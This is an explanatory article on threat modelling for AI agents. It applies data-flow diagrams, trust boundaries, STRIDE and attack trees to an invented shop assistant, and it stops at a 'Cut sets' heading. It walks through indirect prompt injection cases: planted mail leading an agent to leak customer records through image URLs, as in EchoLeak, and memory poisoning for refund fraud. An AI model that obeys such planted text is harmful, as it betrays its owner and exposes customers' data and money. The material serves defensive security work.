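# Threat modelling for AI agents: trust boundaries, attack trees and indirect prompt injection

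## Agents, untrusted content and threat modelling

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. The tools might search a mailbox, open a web page, pay a bill or send a message, and they act with the authority of the agent's owner. Much of what the agent reads comes from other people, such as senders of mail, publishers of web pages and customers filling in forms. Some of them may try to make the agent do something its owner would never ask for by putting instructions in the text, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Threat modelling is a way to work out where such an attack could enter a system, what it could reach and which measures might stop it. Engineers at Microsoft did much to develop the practice from about 1999.

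### How an agent works

A chatbot returns text, and the person who reads it takes any action. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to illustrate how an agent differs. A chatbot helps a person word a message, whereas an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it without further help.

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Its only input at each step is its context, meaning all the text and images it receives, whatever their source. A tool is a function in ordinary software, which the model requests by writing out the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model reads that request, runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next step.

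Take an invented shop that sells kitchenware online and uses a support assistant. The assistant can read the support inbox, search the order records, open web pages, issue refunds and send mail. A member of staff, who is the assistant's user, asks it to deal with a complaint about a cracked kettle. The run might go like this:

1. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the staff member's request. The model asks for the complaint.
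2. The program fetches the customer's mail and adds it to the context. The mail gives an order number, so the model asks for the order record.
3. The record shows a £40 kettle that arrived two days ago. The model opens the courier's tracking page to see whether the driver reported any damage.
4. The driver did. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount.
5. The model sends the customer a confirmation, writes a line to the staff member and requests no more tools, which ends the loop.

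In each pass, the agent reads, plans and acts. The planner is the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next and with what arguments. In this assistant, as in most, the planner is the model. Tool authority is what the tools may read, change or send on the owner's behalf. Here it covers every order record and the shop's money, although the task concerned only one kettle.

By the time the model calls the refund tool, the staff member has written perhaps one sentence of the context, and the customer and the courier have written some of the rest. Untrusted content is anything in the context that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered, which includes the mail and the tracking page. The order record is harder to classify because it looks like the shop's own data but may contain a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. The label depends on who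 could have written the text and implies nothing about their honesty, so it applies to customers' complaints about broken kettles even though nearly all of them are true.

Agents with this sort of reach are now consumer products. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, a set of always-on agents in ChatGPT. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each dot works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

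On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one errand described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought has dropped in price, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The same errand therefore involves both reading text the store wrote and claiming money. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

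Meta's Muse agent connects to its owner's email and can also connect to a car or a home. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, recalls in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the team had never before given software access to their inboxes, calendars and a shell (a command line that can run other programs) and left it unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Sheasha also accepts that any agent of this kind will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, so it evidently does not consider the problem solved.

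### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" predates AI agent products. In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text included an instruction to output a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 did so. A day later, the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, a well-known weakness in software that queries databases.

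In that older attack, SQL injection, a program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input into prewritten text. A visitor who types part of a command where the program expected a name can get the database to run it. Applications built on GPT-3 combined the developer's instructions with the user's text in much the same way. Databases can prevent the attack by taking the input separately, so that it is never treated as part of the command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he thought one would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures.

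These early attacks were direct prompt injection, in which a user types input that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. A public example came within days. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to post nonsense, a political threat and the instructions the startup had given it. Because the bot could only post replies, the attacks caused little more than embarrassment.

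Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied applications that fetch text for themselves. Because such an application takes in whatever it retrieves and can also call other programs, an attacker can affect its users remotely, without opening it. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes the setting as a model that retrieves websites, documents and emails to summarise them, make recommendations or help answer mail. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on applications they had built for the purpose and on live systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to the survey, they ran most of the experiments by hand. The work showed that such attacks are possible, but gave much less evidence of how often they would succeed.

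Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows instructions that someone placed in content it reads, as if its user had given them. In the shop, an attacker could send an ordinary-looking complaint that includes a request, meant for the assistant, for other customers' order records. The attacker has no password and no access to the shop's systems, but the assistant is authorised to search the records and send mail. When a staff member tells the assistant to deal with the complaint, it reads the request and, if the model complies, sends the records in a reply from the shop's own address.

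People often use "jailbreaking" for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, but they are different problems. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. With indirect prompt injection, the user is usually a victim, and the planted request can be ordinary. The shop's assistant routinely issues refunds and mails order details, and these actions become harmful here because of who asked for them. A model that reliably refuses to produce forbidden material could therefore still hand over the customer list.

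The categories overlap. Planted text can use jailbreaking techniques to get past a refusal. Direct injection also resembles jailbreaking because the attacker is the person typing in both cases, but it targets an application's instructions rather than the model's general rules.

### The four questions of threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. The representation matters because a drawing is much easier to change than finished software that other software depends on. Most current methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, who led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024)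 has a team ask what it is working on, what can go wrong, how it will respond and, at the end, whether it did a good job.

Many teams change the opening question to "What are we building?" Shostack objects because that wording leads a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that nobody wants to reopen, instead of just the part it is changing. Teams usually answer the opening question with a picture, most often a data-flow diagram, though Shostack accepts a whiteboard sketch.

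Shostack concedes that a narrow analysis can miss threats that appear only when several parts are considered together, but accepts this because wider analyses produce fewer findings a team can act on. This trade-off looks worse for agents. Suppose the shop's assistant already reads mail and the developers now want to add the refund tool. Neither reading mail nor a refund tool that only staff can operate does much harm alone, but giving both to one model is dangerous, so the developers have to examine at least everything that feeds the model's context.

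The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that an executive and an engineer can both answer it. The technical vocabulary is less settled. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some people in security also use the word for the attacker. Using "threat" only for the action and "adversary" for the person or group who would carry it out is clearer. An asset is anything the owner wants to protect.

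Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI systems is to identify assets before considering attacks. Its list of assets extends well beyond databases and passwords to the integrity of the instructions and data in the context, the integrity of an agent's actions, and users' trust in what the system tells them. For the shop, the obvious assets are the customer records and the money used for refunds. The shop's email address is a less obvious asset, because customers believe messages sent from it.

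Microsoft would have a team ask who the adversary is, what it wants and how the system could help it. One plausible adversary for the shop is a customer who wants a refund for a kettle that works. Another is a stranger who wants a list of names and home addresses. Both can email the support inbox, but neither has a staff login. Such assumptions greatly affect the threat model, because an adversary with a staff login could search the records directly and would not need the assistant.

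Teams choose controls when they answer the third question. A control is any measure that blocks a step of an attack, makes it less likely or limits its damage. Shostack avoids asking "How are we going to fix that?" because a fix is only one possible response. The shop could eliminate the risk of fraudulent refunds by never giving the assistant a refund tool, transfer some of it to an insurer, or accept it as a cost of trading. A team may also decide against a feature. Shostack's example is a signup process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company has a heavy duty to secure but never uses again.

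Practitioners differ slightly on the last question. The Manifesto asks whether the team did a "good enough" job, which suits organisations that are just starting. Shostack, one of its fifteen signatories, prefers "good", arguing that it is hard to say what would be enough and that "good enough" draws attention away from the long run. Over the long run, a team could check whether penetration tests (attacks by hired testers), bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or less severe problems. Shostack bases his case for the method on experience with companies that adopted it, and the white paper does not compare them with companies that did not.

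### Why the method suits agents

When a model in a bare chat window reads the complaint with the planted passage, the worst likely result is a misleading summary. If the same model has the shop's five tools attached, the same complaint could give an attacker access to the customer records. The harm depends on what the model connects to as well as on the model, so no test of the model alone can measure it.

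*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The shop's assistant meets all three. Checking for the trifecta is a good first step, but it covers only data theft. An attacker could obtain a fraudulent refund without private data or an outgoing message, using only untrusted content and a tool that issues payments, so a team that checked only for the trifecta would miss this attack.

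A dot works across whichever apps its owner chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Owners of the same product therefore face very different losses if one connects only a calendar and another connects a work mailbox and a payment account.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. By the company's account, training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as capabilities and access expand. In May 2025 Anthropic would have refused outright to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access was routine.

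Threat modelling needs some adjustment for agents. It was developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Microsoft therefore wants teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe failures, and to look closely at tools and memory, through which one failure can spread to other components. It also reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. Microsoft gives no figures for this, but the shop is an example. Its inbox is supposed to accept mail from anyone and its refund tool is supposed to issue refunds when the assistant calls it, so the problem appears only when someone traces a sentence from the inbox to the refund tool.

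## Drawing an agent as a data-flow diagram with trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows a system's outside parties, processes and data stores, and the data moving between them. A team can use it to trace a sentence from the shop's inbox to its refund tool. The most important lines for security are trust boundaries, which data crosses when it moves between parts that the team controls or trusts to different degrees. These are harder to place for an agent than for ordinary software because text from many sources is mixed together inside the model.

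### The notation

The diagram needs five symbols, which Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines in much the usual way:

- An outside party (a rectangle) is a person or a piece of software that the team does not control. Many textbooks call it an external entity.
- A process (a rounded rectangle) receives data and changes it or passes it on.
- A data store (a drum) keeps data, permanently or for a while.
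- A data flow (an arrow) shows data moving between the other parts.
- A trust boundary (a dashed outline) encloses parts that share a level of trust.

A data store cannot send its contents anywhere by itself, so every flow must start or end at a process. An arrow straight from the shop's inbox to its order database would leave out the software in between, which is the part an attacker would want to influence.

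Placing trust boundaries takes judgement, but a workable rule is to draw one wherever there is a change in who can write the data or in the authority used to act on it. Mail crosses a boundary on its way to the assistant because strangers write it. A refund request crosses one between the planner and the refund tool because only the tool can spend money, even though both are the shop's own software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, has students do something similar for a hypothetical platform that holds ten million patients' records, drawing the agent as a process with a separate boundary between it and each tool it calls.

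### Building the shop's diagram

The shop is invented, so its assistant can have most of the features that cause trouble in real ones. It keeps the five tools it used on the kettle complaint. Suppose the shop has now added a search over company documents, a memory that carries notes from one task to the next, and a chat window where staff type requests and read replies. The chat window also loads images. A team could draw all this in six steps:

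1. Put the outside parties around the edge. They are the staff member, the people who exchange mail with the support address, and the operators of websites, including the courier's.
2. Put the planner in the middle, with a process in front of it that assembles the context.
3. Add a process for each tool, since the tools differ in authority, and one for the chat window, which runs in the staff member's browser.
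4. Add four stores: the inbox, the company documents, the order database and the memory.
5. Draw the flows. Each tool receives arguments from the planner, and most tools return something to the context.
6. Draw the boundaries.

Two outgoing flows are easy to miss because the features that create them seem only to bring data in, but each needs an arrow on the diagram. When the web tool opens a page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain other data. The chat window can send data out the same way when a reply includes an image, because the browser automatically requests the image from the server named in its address.

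Going through the data flows one at a time gives more useful trust boundaries than drawing a single outline around everything the shop owns. The single outline would put the inbox, the documents and the order database on the trusted side, although outsiders wrote part of their contents.

| Flow across a boundary | Who can write the data | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff request to context | The staff member, and anyone whose text they paste in | The whole task, as intended |
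| Customer mail to context | Anyone who knows the support address | The reply and every later tool call |
| Web page to context | The publisher, and anyone who can post on the page | The same |
| Company documents to context | Staff, and suppliers whose manuals staff have filed | The same |
| Order record to context | The shop's software, and the customer through the delivery note | The same |
| Memory to context | The planner on earlier tasks, and so anyone whose text it read then | Later tasks, including other customers' |
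| Planner to order search | Anyone with text in the context | Whose records enter the context |
| Planner to refund tool | Anyone with text in the context | The shop's money |
| Planner to mail tool | Anyone with text in the context | What leaves, to whom, under the shop's name |
| Planner to web tool | Anyone with text in the context | Which site gets a request, and what data the address contains |
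| Planner to chat window | Anyone with text in the context | What the staff member believes, and which images the browser requests |
| Planner to memory | Anyone with text in the context | What later tasks start from |

A conventional review would produce something like the top half of the table, except for the memory row. The bottom half looks odd because it lists strangers as possible writers of everything the planner sends, even though the planner belongs to the shop.

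### How the context merges the flows

Software outside the model can enforce the boundaries in the top half of the table. The mail tool can drop attachments, and the web tool can refuse any address not on a list. The program then joins everything into one context. Security architect Christian Schneider observes in a 2026 conference talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, that the planner therefore has "no privileged instruction port", meaning no separate input that only the developer or user can write to.

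The program can label the mail as a customer's, but the label is only more text. A model may have learned to give labelled text less weight, which helps, but no code inside the model prevents a sentence in the mail from affecting which tool is called next. A boundary drawn around the planner therefore shows what the team intends, but nothing inside the planner enforces it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the assembly of the context as its own security boundary. This makes sense because it is the last point at which ordinary software can still track the source of each piece of text.

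The planner's output must then count as untrusted once its input does. Suppose each item in the context has a trust level. Any of them may have affected the output, so the output can rank no higher than the lowest:

trust(output) ≤ min(trust(item 1), trust(item 2), …, trust(item n))

Before the assistant opens the complaint about the kettle, its context holds the developer's instructions and the staff member's request, and a tool call can have the same trust level as the staff member. Once the assistant opens the complaint, every call has the complaint's trust level, even if the call concerns something else. The refund the assistant requests may be correct, but the refund tool receives an order number and an amount either way, and these don't show whether the staff member or the complaint's author prompted the request.

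This rule is pessimistic, since models often ignore planted text. It also marks almost everything a support assistant does as untrusted, because the assistant's job begins with reading a stranger's mail. The alternative is to assume that the planner will notice which sentences to disregard, but that assumption excludes the attack the threat model is meant to examine.

Merging also multiplies the paths from sources to outgoing flows. The shop's context has five sources that outsiders can write to (mail, web pages, documents, order records and memory), and the planner has six outgoing flows. Any source can affect any outgoing flow, so there are 5 × 6 = 30 paths. Connecting one more source, such as a product review feed, adds six paths, but the developer may well think of it as a small change because it adds only one arrow to the diagram.

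If the assistant has memory, clearing the context at the end of each task isn't enough to return the planner to a trusted state, because a note saved during one customer's complaint can be loaded during another's days later. Although the note looks like the assistant's own work, by the rule above it deserves no more trust than the least trusted thing the assistant had read before writing it.

A fixed data-flow diagram works for an agent if it shows every flow the tools permit, including ones the designers never expected. If the web tool can open any address, its arrow has to go to the whole web, even though the shop only had tracking pages in mind. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that an agent's trust boundaries are not static, because the model's output determines at run time which ones the agent crosses. Nobody can predict those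 crossings from the code, but the boundary between the planner and the refund tool stays in the same place on every run while the traffic over it varies.

### Applying STRIDE to the planner and the memory

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, and its name comes from their initials. Microsoft's teams used to look at a diagram and brainstorm, but Shostack found that this worked much better with some structure. Each kind of threat violates a property that the system should have:

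- Spoofing, or impersonating someone or something, violates authentication.
- Tampering, or modifying data or code, violates integrity.
- Repudiation, or denying an action, violates non-repudiation, which is the ability to prove who did what.
- Information disclosure violates confidentiality.
- Denial of service violates availability.
- Elevation of privilege, or gaining capabilities without proper authorisation, violates authorisation.

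In the STRIDE-per-element variant, a team considers only the threats that apply to the type of each symbol on the diagram. All six threats apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow, and those three plus repudiation apply to a data store. Spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party.

Here is the result for the shop's planner and its memory:

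| Threat | Planner | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger's mail contains text that the planner takes for a staff instruction | Not on the checklist for stores |
| Tampering | Planted text changes the plan, so the planner searches for other customers' orders | A planted passage leads the planner to save a false note, such as a customer's right to refunds without checks |
| Repudiation | The staff member denies asking for a refund, and no record shows which text prompted it | No record shows which task or mail a note came from |
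| Information disclosure | The planner puts one customer's address in a reply to another | A note about one customer appears in another's case |
| Denial of service | A message keeps the planner calling tools until it runs out of budget | Junk notes crowd out useful ones |
| Elevation of privilege | A person with only an email address gets the use of the refund tool | Not on the checklist for stores |

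One planted complaint could account for four of the planner's rows (spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege), so a team that counted rows would mistake one problem for four. The tampering label can also suggest the wrong remedy. Engineers usually counter tampering with access restrictions and integrity checks, but neither would help here, because the complaint arrives unaltered through the shop's normal complaints channel.

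The threats a team identifies also depend on which symbol it picks for the model. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing the language model as a data store but chose a process, partly because a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. They ran the model on their own infrastructure, and remark that if they had reached it through a provider's interface, they would have drawn it as an external entity and worried mainly about spoofing and repudiation.

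Most agents use a model that another company hosts. Treating that model purely as an outside party would be a mistake, because it would drop tampering and elevation of privilege from the checklist, the two categories that best fit indirect prompt injection. The shop can show the provider as an outside party if it wants to examine the connection, but the planner should stay on the diagram as a process, whoever runs the model.

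### Eight boundaries in a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew a system that answers questions from patients and doctors. They adapted it from openCHA, an open-source framework for health assistants. The orchestrator does the agent's work. Its Task Planner works out a strategy with the language model, and its Task Executor fetches patient data and calls outside services. The diagram has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores, thirty-three data flows and eight trust boundaries.

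| Boundary | What is inside | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The patient or doctor | Questions to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and its patient database | Requests from the web application and the Task Executor |
| External resources | A translator, a medical knowledge base and analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Task Executor, Task Planner and a store of intermediate data | Exchanges with the web application, platform, outside services and language model |
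| LLM interaction | The language model | Everything going into or out of the model |
| External communication | The third-party source of model files | Model updates |
| Model management | The deployment process and the store of models | Data from the third-party source or the language model |
| Data logging and metrics | The monitoring process and its logs | Data from the language model |

Three of the eight (external communication, model management, and data logging and metrics) have no counterpart in the shop's diagram. A poisoned model file would be a serious risk for a hospital that runs its own model, but a shop that uses a provider's model leaves most of that risk with the provider.

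The method assumes that components inside a boundary trust one another, and the analysis generally does not examine the flows between them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) confirm in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* that they assumed these flows were secure. This assumption can hide threats within the orchestrator. Suppose someone has altered an article in the medical knowledge base. The article crosses a boundary when the Task Executor fetches it. It may then stay in the intermediate data store until the Task Planner reads it. The method gives analysts no reason to examine that later flow, because it lies wholly within the orchestrator.

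A rule based on who can write the data would also have put a boundary between the intermediate store and the Task Planner, because the store holds outsiders' text. The boundary around the language model limits the damage this omission does to the analysis. Nagaraja and Bahsi list indirect prompt injection as a threat to the model, with the example of a manipulated knowledge base that leads to wrong medical recommendations.

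The 2025 study sets aside the problem of overreliance by assuming that the model's output is trustworthy, but its list of trust boundaries treats data leaving the model as untrusted. An agent's designers should treat the output as untrusted.

### Attacks in which every step is permitted

A more basic objection is that checking parts one at a time misses attacks in which no single part does anything wrong. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a review of an office assistant. Its mailbox access is authenticated and limited, its document retrieval filters what it fetches, only authorised people can reach the model and its standing instructions, and its tools check permissions against a list. An outsider can still get data out of the assistant even though every part passes the review.

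This is based on EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. An attacker sends an email containing invisible text. Some days later the recipient asks Copilot to summarise recent messages, and Copilot retrieves the email along with the others. Copilot's reply includes an image whose address contains private text, which the browser transmits when it loads the image. The recipient never has to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its own servers.

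Schneider's example slightly favours the objection, because the imagined reviewer asks who can access the model but never whether text in the context could change the plan. The tampering row for the shop's planner covers that second question, so a more careful reviewer would have flagged the planner. But that review still would not have told the team what an attacker could reach through the planner, which determines whether the finding is a nuisance or a breach. Nagaraja and Bahsi came to a similar view of their own earlier method, writing in their 2026 risk assessment that threats listed for each component tend to be vague because nothing connects them to a final harm.

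Schneider responds by tracing whole paths and keeping STRIDE for the individual parts. The data-flow diagram already shows the paths, so this needs no new drawing. One path through the shop uses only flows that the shop designed. It starts with a stranger's complaint, which the mail tool puts in the context. The planner then searches for other customers' orders, the records come back into the context, and the planner writes a chat reply that includes an image from the stranger's server.

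To find such paths, Schneider divides an agent into five zones: the inputs, the planning, the tools, the memory and the messages between agents. The team picks an entry point and asks at each zone what the text could cause next and what would stop it. The shop has only one agent, so it needs only the first four zones. In the memory zone, the team finds a slower version of the refund fraud, in which a complaint on Monday puts a false note in memory and the agent acts on it on Thursday during a different staff member's task. Someone who reviewed either day's work alone would see little wrong with it.

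Slow attacks like these have been studied less. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up across sessions. Chu sorted the papers without a second reader, so the finer counts are rough, but a few sorting errors are unlikely to explain finding no such benchmark at all.

Chu also presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack confined to another layer. This is a good argument against relying on one filter. It is less relevant to the attack chains that worry Schneider, because when an attack passes through several layers, a control at any of them may be able to detect it.

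With thirty combinations of source and outgoing flow, the shop's team can trace its paths by hand. Larger systems need software. Leath and Huang describe TITO, a tool that reads an agent's code and looks for paths. They ran it on a representative assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats were medium-severity cases of data crossing a boundary without a check, which a busy team might have put off. Together, they showed that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user and the database.

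That assistant was an easy target because it had no permission checks between the model's output and its tools. Leath and Huang were also describing their own tool, and they do not compare its findings with a human team's. Still, the example shows that scoring the severity of each finding separately can hide how serious several findings are in combination.

### Catalogues of attacks on agents

Tracing a path only works for attacks that someone on the team thinks of. Three public catalogues, which have different purposes, can help the team think of more.

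*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released it in December 2025. At least four of the risks apply to the shop: agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), and human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) does not apply, since the shop has only one agent.

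Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks on their list are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of them, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. They give none for identity and privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or trust exploitation, so a team should not assume that all ten are equally well documented.

*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a larger catalogue that describes attacks by what the attacker is trying to do at each point. The July 2026 release has sixteen of these goals, called tactics, such as initial access, persistence and exfiltration (moving data out of the system to someone not entitled to it). Each tactic covers specific techniques, with tags for the kind of system they affect, including agents, and a maturity label such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized".

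Two ATLAS techniques match the second half of the shop's path. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an attacker uses an agent to operate its tools and so gains greater privileges on the system. In *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, sensitive data leaves in the arguments of an ordinary-looking tool call, such as an email or an update to a customer record. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. A threat model that cites ATLAS should therefore record which release the team used.

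*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. MAESTRO originally divided an agent's technology into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *MAESTRO v2* for open review. This version has ten layers in three domains.

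The layers can be hard to apply consistently. Leath and Huang put the effects of tool calls in layer 4 at one point and describe layer 4 as deployment infrastructure at another. Schneider uses MAESTRO only at the end, to check whether the team has overlooked part of the system, and it seems better suited to that than to finding attacks.

The shop had to ask who can write the data to discover that customers can type a delivery note into an order record. None of the catalogues could have included that detail. The final check against MAESTRO is still worth doing, because going through the evaluation and observability layer reveals that the shop's diagram has no store for logs. Without one, the shop can't address either of the repudiation threats in its STRIDE table, and after a fraudulent refund nobody could work out which message had prompted it.

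## Turning the diagram into an attack tree

The shop's data-flow diagram has thirty combinations of source and outgoing flow, but only some of them would get a customer list out of the company. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and breaks it into steps that are either alternatives or jointly required. A team can then count the attacks it has thought of and work out which steps it would have to block to stop all of them.

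### Roots, branches and leaves

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method, although engineers had long used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to analyse accidents. The root, at the top, is the attacker's goal. The nodes below it are subgoals, and the leaves at the bottom are steps that the team does not break down further. Every node above the leaves is either an OR node, which the attacker can reach through any one of its children, or an AND node, which requires all of them.

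Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud. Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In his example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination.

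The article's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. The tree includes many easier ways to read someone's mail than breaking the encryption, such as recording what they type, yet people tended to worry about the length of PGP's keys. Schneier compares a longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. The shop would make the same mistake if it spent a month choosing between models while its chat window loaded images from any server.

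### The shop's tree

A root such as "someone compromises the assistant" doesn't help much, because the branches under it will be just as vague. Christian Schneider, the security architect who divides an agent into five zones, has teams write each goal as a hostile user story that gives a persona, what that persona wants and the resulting harm. In the shop's case, a stranger with only an email address wants to get customers' order records from the assistant and sell the names and home addresses. The root is then "customer records leave the company".

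The team can find the steps by following the diagram's arrows backwards from that goal. Three of the planner's six outgoing flows can carry data out of the company: the mail tool, the web tool, and the chat window when the browser requests an image. None of them can carry the records unless the planner has them, so the planner must be able to query the order database. The stranger can't operate the planner directly, so the model has to follow text that the stranger wrote, and that text has to reach the context. The team's draft looks like this:

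- Customer records leave the company (AND)
  - Planted text enters the context (OR)
    - in a customer's mail
    - on a web page
    - in a company document
    - in a note in the assistant's memory
  - The model follows the planted text
  - The planner can query the order database
  - The records get out (OR)
    - in a mail
    - in the address of an image in the chat window
    - in the address of a web request

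The ability to query the database belongs on the tree because the attack would fail without it, even though it is a precondition and not something the attacker does. Nagaraja and Bahsi also mix preconditions with attack steps in the trees they drew for their healthcare assistant.

### Counting the attacks

Two people who analyse the same system will probably draw different trees. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, deal with this by defining what a tree means, which is the set of attacks it describes. Each attack is a collection of leaves. A single leaf stands for one attack with one step. An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its children. For an AND node, one takes an attack from each child and joins them together, in every possible combination:

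attacks(A OR B) = attacks(A) ∪ attacks(B)

attacks(A AND B) = {a ∪ b : a ∈ attacks(A), b ∈ attacks(B)}

As long as no leaf appears twice, the numbers of attacks therefore add at an OR node and multiply at an AND node. The shop's tree has four ways in, one step for the model, one for the database and three ways out, which makes 4 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 12 attacks. In one of them, the planted text arrives by email and the records leave in an image URL, much as in EchoLeak. Schneider's worked example, in which a malicious tool steals a developer's credentials, also has four steps that must all succeed. Only one step has alternatives, two in all, so that tree contains two attacks.

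Suppose a colleague puts the three exits at the top of the shop's tree and repeats everything else under each one. The new tree has 21 leaves instead of nine, but it yields the same twelve attacks, so the two trees are equivalent by Mauw and Oostdijk's definition. A team that can't agree on a layout can therefore list the attacks from each tree and compare the lists. Mauw and Oostdijk also give two rewriting rules that can turn any tree into any equivalent one.

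Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a multiset, in which the same step can occur more than once. Repetition affects how long an attack takes and how much it costs, but plain sets are enough to determine whether the records can leave at all.

The twelve attacks are the minimal ones, which would fail if any one step were removed. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) counts any set of leaves as an attack, including one where the attacker plants text in both an email and a web page when either would be enough. Nine leaves make 512 sets, and 105 of them succeed, because there are 15 ways to choose one or more entrances and 7 ways to choose one or more exits. Extra steps never make a successful attack fail, so each of the 105 contains at least one of the twelve.

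### Steps that have to happen in order

An AND node does not show which step comes first. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds a third kind of node, SAND, whose children must happen in the order drawn. In the paper's example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. One route is to gain an ordinary user's privileges and then exploit a flaw that raises them, which only works in that order. The other is to exploit two flaws in the login system, which can be done in either order, so an AND node is enough.

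It is tempting to put the shop's four steps into a single sequence, but that would leave out a real attack. Suppose a staff member asks the assistant to apologise to everyone whose parcel is late. The planner fetches the orders before it opens any complaints, so the records are already in the context when the planted text arrives, and the text only has to get them sent. The query has to come before the exit, but it can come before or after the planted text:

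SAND(AND(SAND(planted text enters, model follows it), planner queries database), records get out)

There are still twelve attacks, but the order matters when choosing controls, because a check that runs only when the planner requests records would miss planted text that arrives later.

### Cut sets

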